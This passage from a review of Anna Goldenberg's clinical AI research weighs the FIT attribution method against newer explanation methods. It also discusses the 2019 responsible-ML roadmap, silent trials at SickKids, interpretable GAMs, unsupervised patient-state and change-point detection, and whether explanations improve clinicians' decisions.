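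Replacing masked values with zeros also helped integrated gradients in the test, because the method measures importance relative to zeros. With averages instead, its CPD dropped from 0.342 to 0.172. Kim and colleagues later found that zeros produce much less realistic records than carrying the last value forward.

It would be fairer to compare FIT with methods that also explain changes in the prediction, as two recent projects do. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) attributes the change between consecutive predictions to individual features and, unlike FIT, gives the direction of each effect as well as its size. It uses Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over the possible orders of adding the features. FIT in effect adds each new reading first, and occlusion adds it last. When lactate and acidity are each enough to raise the risk, FIT therefore gives both nearly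 full credit and occlusion gives both almost none, while Shapley values split the credit between them. Kim and Mun's poster reports more faithful and stable explanations than existing methods on clinical data.

*Delta-XAI*, by Kim and colleagues, reports direct figures for FIT. It treats the difference between two predictions as the output of a single function, so methods built to explain one prediction can explain a change. In this test, the model predicted death within 24 hours, and masked values were carried forward from earlier readings. Only LIME had a lower CPD than FIT, both here and on a second dataset, where the task was predicting sepsis. SWING did best. It is a form of integrated gradients that starts from the patient's recent past instead of from zeros, similar to a fix Hardt and colleagues tried in 2019.

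This still isn't quite a test of the 2020 method, because Kim and colleagues had to modify FIT to work in their framework. The test also removed 50 observations, but the latest hour contained only 32. At least 18 therefore came from earlier hours, and FIT's formula doesn't score earlier observations for the latest change. FIT's one success was in identifying observations whose removal made little difference. It was the best of the 15 methods at this on both clinical datasets, after Kim and colleagues averaged each observation's scores over neighbouring prediction times.

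The recent evidence against FIT is also less independent than it seems, because Changhun Kim and Eunho Yang co-wrote *TIMING*, *DeltaSHAP* and *Delta-XAI*.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a July 2026 study by other researchers, reports a more favorable result for FIT. It used three small forecasting formulas with two successive readings of one feature. Only one formula really depended on the earlier reading. In another, the earlier reading appeared in a term that is always zero for realistic data. All the gradient methods tested gave that reading a score of 0.20 or more, while FIT correctly gave it zero. But FIT also missed the one real dependency on the earlier reading, so a method that always returned zero would have produced the same results.

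The study reverses FIT's definition, but it still describes FIT, WinIT and Dynamask as the most promising starting points for a better method because they replace hidden values with realistic ones.

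## Where explanation fits in Goldenberg's case for trustworthy clinical AI

Even a perfect attribution method would remove only one of the obstacles Goldenberg sees to using AI in hospitals. Her SickKids profile page, *Anna Goldenberg*, lists three shortcomings of current machine learning. Models make too many errors on rare critical events such as cardiac arrest. Their predictions lack explanations, so clinicians find it hard to act on predictions that contradict clinical intuition. And when a hospital adopts an imperfect model, its errors can feed back into later care and data.

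Explanation doesn't help much with the first problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an arrest follows one in every 1,000 hourly risk scores, and a model catches 90% of the arrests and raises no alarm in 95% of the other hours. About one alarm in 57 would be real. FIT could identify the reading behind each false alarm, but staff would still have to check every one. They might not have long to do it. Goldenberg told Shea in *Q&A*, a 2019 Toronto Life interview, that the aim was to detect cardiac arrest five minutes before it occurs.

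Feedback from a deployed model can also distort the data used to retrain it. If an alarm brings a doctor to the bedside in time to prevent an arrest, the record shows an alarm and no arrest. A model retrained on that record could learn that the warning signs were harmless.

### The 2019 roadmap

Goldenberg was senior author of a roadmap for responsible machine learning in health care, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2019. In the announcement from SickKids hospital, *Global, collaborative effort leads to development of a world-first roadmap* (2019), Goldenberg said that most of these systems were being developed "in silos, away from the real-world clinical problems" they would affect. One example was a model trained on data from adults to predict sepsis in children, whose symptoms may differ.

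The roadmap has seven steps: choose a problem that matters to clinical teams, scrutinise the data, consider the ethics, evaluate the model rigorously, report its limits, deploy it responsibly, and plan for regulation. Explanation has no step of its own and comes up mainly under evaluation, as a way for experts to find mistakes before anyone uses the model.

The roadmap's example is a model that predicted infection with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium. Clinicians found that the medications the model associated with high risk included oral vancomycin, which treats the infection. The model had partly learned to recognise patients whose doctors already suspected the diagnosis. Its developers fixed this by using only data from at least two days before the diagnosis. The roadmap argues that a model can be useful without being explainable, but that a clearly flawed explanation may be a reason to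 retrain it.

The roadmap also raises doubts that no explanation could settle. It criticises a popular benchmark, predicting hospital deaths from the first 48 hours of intensive-care data, because a model can score well by recognising patients who are already receiving end-of-life care. Staff would learn nothing new from an alert about such a patient. FIT's main clinical test a year later used a similar task, so even its best result there is little evidence of whether the alerts would have been useful.

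Explanation also had a limited role in regulation. Under US rules as the roadmap described them in 2019, decision-support software could be exempt from regulation as a medical device only if professionals could understand the basis for its recommendations and it did not process medical images or signals. A cardiac arrest model that uses signals from bedside monitors would fail the second condition, however clear its explanations were.

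### Silent trials

In the roadmap, a model goes through a silent trial before deployment. It makes predictions for current patients, but the people treating them don't see the output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), including Goldenberg, report one such trial from SickKids in *The silent trial*. Their model uses ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which infants have an obstruction that will need surgery. They hoped to spare the others some invasive tests.

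The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out images from the original dataset. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, on 523 kidneys from new patients seen between August and December 2020. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructions were on the right side, but giving the model age and side as extra inputs barely helped. The main problem was that the original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85, and after retraining, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

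This model already had explanatory heatmaps showing which parts of an image mattered most to the prediction. Kwong and colleagues found the fault by discussing possible causes across disciplines and comparing the two datasets, and they don't credit the heatmaps with helping. A heatmap describes one prediction, so it can't show that predictions in general have stopped matching outcomes.

The team also used the trial to check for bias and ask families what they thought. Sensitivity was above 90% in every subgroup they examined, including those defined by sex and postal code, although specificity varied much more. Of 44 respondents, 68% supported using AI in their care. The rest worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it.

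A second SickKids project deals with a harder case, in which the risk estimate is continuously updated. In *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022) set out a six-month silent trial of up to 1,200 patients in a 42-bed children's ICU. The team trained the model on cardiac arrests but wants it to estimate the overall risk of deterioration, for which hospital records have no reliable label. Some apparent false alarms in the old data may have been correct warnings of emergencies that staff noticed and prevented.

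The protocol therefore uses clinical judgment as the reference. Medical trainees who aren't responsible for the patient's care scan a code at the bedside and enter their own risk estimate. The screen then shows the model's estimates over time as a trend line. Trainees drag the last point to where they think it should be and can type in a reason. Asking for their first estimate before showing the model's reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. Comparing a trainee's first and second estimates shows how much seeing the model's output changed their judgment.

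In this design, the clinicians explain their judgment to the developers. The interface shows clinicians no feature scores, only a risk trend, which the team considers more useful for deciding what to do than a single prediction. The paper describes a plan and the software for it but reports no trial results.

In *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning*, McCradden, Anderson and colleagues (2022), again including Goldenberg, argue that existing research ethics oversight can be adapted to this kind of work. Kwong and colleagues describe the SickKids pathway as three stages: exploratory development, a silent trial, and a prospective clinical evaluation in which the model can influence care. Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022) replied to the framework in *Broadening the Ethical Scope*. They praised the second and third stages but had concerns about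 the first, and asked why McCradden and colleagues expected others to accept the framework. Kwong and colleagues report that SickKids has implemented its pathway at scale, which partly answers that question, but only for one hospital.

Goldenberg still supported this approach in 2025, when she and 27 co-authors published a commentary in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025). They call silent trials under-used and introduce an international consortium to develop guidance on them. They recommend using the trials to choose risk thresholds, test fairness locally and involve patients, as well as to measure accuracy.

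### Models that are readable by design

Another option is to avoid black boxes. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$g(y) = f_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{D} f_j(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $f_j$ is its curve, and $g$ converts a probability to a scale on which contributions can be added. Anyone can read a patient's score off the curves, so explaining the model doesn't require a generator or a separate attribution method that might misdescribe it.

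In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), Chang, Tan, Goldenberg and colleagues compared several ways of training generalized additive models (GAMs) on ten datasets. The most accurate versions performed about equally well but had learned different curves, so accuracy alone didn't settle which explanation to believe. On data about reoffending in Florida, one model showed almost no effect of race and another showed a strong one.

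A model that seems unbiased may contain hidden bias. Some training methods favour sparse models, which rely on few features. Such a model can leave out race but use a correlated feature, such as postal code. Sparsity can also make predictions less accurate for small groups. On US census data, a sparse model's prediction loss (a penalty that grows with the size of its errors) was 5% higher overall than a denser model's, but 19% higher for people in the "Other" race category. The Florida data showed a similar gap for Asian defendants, but included only 31 of them.

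Readable curves exposed a flaw in some intensive-care data. The predicted risk of death dropped sharply when a measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen to the blood was exactly 332. The average, 332, had been used to fill in missing measurements, and patients without a measurement tended to be healthier. Tree-based GAMs captured the drop, while a smoother type of GAM blurred it and underestimated the risk for patients with nearby values. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs for this reason and because these models spread their weight over more features.

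These models use one row of data per person. A curve for heart rate can show how a reading of 150 affects the prediction, but it doesn't show how the rate has changed since the last hour unless someone adds that change as a feature.

### Patient states and change points

The SickKids interviewees wanted to see how a patient's condition developed, but FIT shows little during a slow decline. Goldenberg's group has also worked on methods for detecting changes in the patient's signals without starting from a risk model.

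Tonekaboni, Eytan and Goldenberg (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning for Time Series with Temporal Neighborhood Coding*, assume that a patient's underlying state usually changes gradually. Their method, TNC, cuts the signals into short windows, and a neural network called an encoder turns each window $W_t$ into a short list of numbers, $Z_t$. A second network, $D$, estimates the probability that two windows come from the same stretch of time. The two networks train together to minimise

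$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{W_t}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{W_l \sim N_t}\log D(Z_t,Z_l) + \mathbb{E}_{W_k \sim \bar N_t}\big[(1-w)\log(1-D(Z_t,Z_k)) + w\log D(Z_t,Z_k)\big]\Big]$$

The neighbourhood $N_t$ contains nearby windows, up to the point where a statistical test detects a change in the signal's behaviour, and $\bar N_t$ contains the windows outside it. The first term trains the networks to recognise neighbours. The second trains them to tell distant windows from neighbours, but with a weight $w$ for the chance that a distant window is in the same state, as when a patient gets worse and then recovers.

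On heart recordings from 25 people with atrial fibrillation, a simple classifier using TNC's output identified the rhythm with 77.8% accuracy. The same kind of network trained on labels from the start reached 94.8%, while two other label-free methods reached 75.5% and 68.6%. TNC could still be useful for conditions that nobody has labelled. However, it turns each window into 64 numbers with no medical names, so someone has to work out what each state means. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest that plotting the states over time could help clinicians plan treatment, but their experiments measured clustering and classification.

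In *Learning Unsupervised Representations for ICU Timeseries*, Weatherhead, Greer and colleagues (2022) adapted TNC to intensive care, where its statistical test works poorly with missing readings. Their version, TRACE, ends a neighbourhood when the signal's correlation with its own earlier values falls below 0.6. TNC took about 100 times as long to train. Using data from SickKids and a public ICU database, they report that a patient's path through the learned states shows progression towards cardiac arrest or circulatory failure.

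A third method, TiVaCPD, looks for the moments when a signal changes, and its output is easier to read. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Interpretable Change Point Detection*, give the example of heart rate and heart rate variability, which normally move in opposite directions. If they start to rise together, that may be a sign of trouble even when each looks normal. TiVaCPD computes one score for changes in the correlations between features and another for changes in their overall distribution. A heatmap then shows which pair of features changed and whether their correlation strengthened or weakened.

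On simulated data with mixed types of change, TiVaCPD had a perfect F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.80 for the next-best method. But it scored 0.64 when only the correlations changed, while a rival scored 0.99, even though one of TiVaCPD's two scores was designed to detect such changes. On real data, it did best but scored only 0.45 for dancing bees and 0.58 for people walking, sitting and standing. Garg and colleagues didn't test it on hospital patients, and it works only on complete recordings, so it couldn't yet support a live alarm.

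### Do explanations improve decisions?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in The Lancet Digital Health in 2021 that an explanation added after the fact may reassure clinicians without improving their decisions. They called for rigorous validation instead. Ghassemi also co-wrote the 2019 roadmap with Goldenberg, and Oakden-Rayner signed the 2025 commentary on silent trials. Ghassemi had already warned in *Framework stresses responsible machine learning*, a University of Toronto news story about the roadmap, that "most problems in human health are not really solvable by a model".

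The studies of clinicians described earlier partly support the objection. The clinicians in Pavia usually agreed with the models, whether the models were right or wrong, but it's unclear how much the explanations influenced them and how much the predictions themselves did. Feature attributions raised trust in the survey by Brown and colleagues, which is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

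Whether an explanation helps probably depends on the kind of error. Suppose a loose sensor reports a heart rate of 210 and the predicted risk jumps. FIT attributes nearly all of the increase to heart rate, so the nurse checks the sensor and dismisses the alarm. Now suppose the reading is correct, but the model was trained on adults and overestimates the risk of a fast heart rate in infants. FIT again attributes the increase to heart rate. Because a fast heart rate is a believable reason for an alarm, a faithful explanation could make the nurse more confident in a wrong prediction.

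The documents Goldenberg has signed contain a partial reply to the objection. The roadmap doesn't treat explanation as necessary for a model to be useful, and it relies on validation to show whether the model works. Explanations then help experts catch errors like the vancomycin one before deployment, and the objection barely applies to that use. It applies more strongly to the use described on Goldenberg's profile page, which is helping clinicians act on a prediction that contradicts their intuition. The intuition is sometimes right, and a persuasive explanation could lead clinicians to abandon it.

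To find out, researchers would have to compare clinicians' decisions with and without explanations, for both correct and incorrect model predictions. The ICU protocol already records each trainee's estimate before and after they see the model's. Researchers could extend it by showing FIT scores to half of the trainees, but they would also need a measure of who was right that didn't depend on the trainees' revised estimates.

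The kidney model is the clearest case of a SickKids system that shows explanations to staff. Its test interface displays a heatmap beside the predicted probability of surgery, but Kwong and colleagues don't report whether the heatmaps changed anyone's judgment. Neither the kidney interface nor the ICU trial's workflow includes FIT, so neither project is evidence that clinicians have used it in care.
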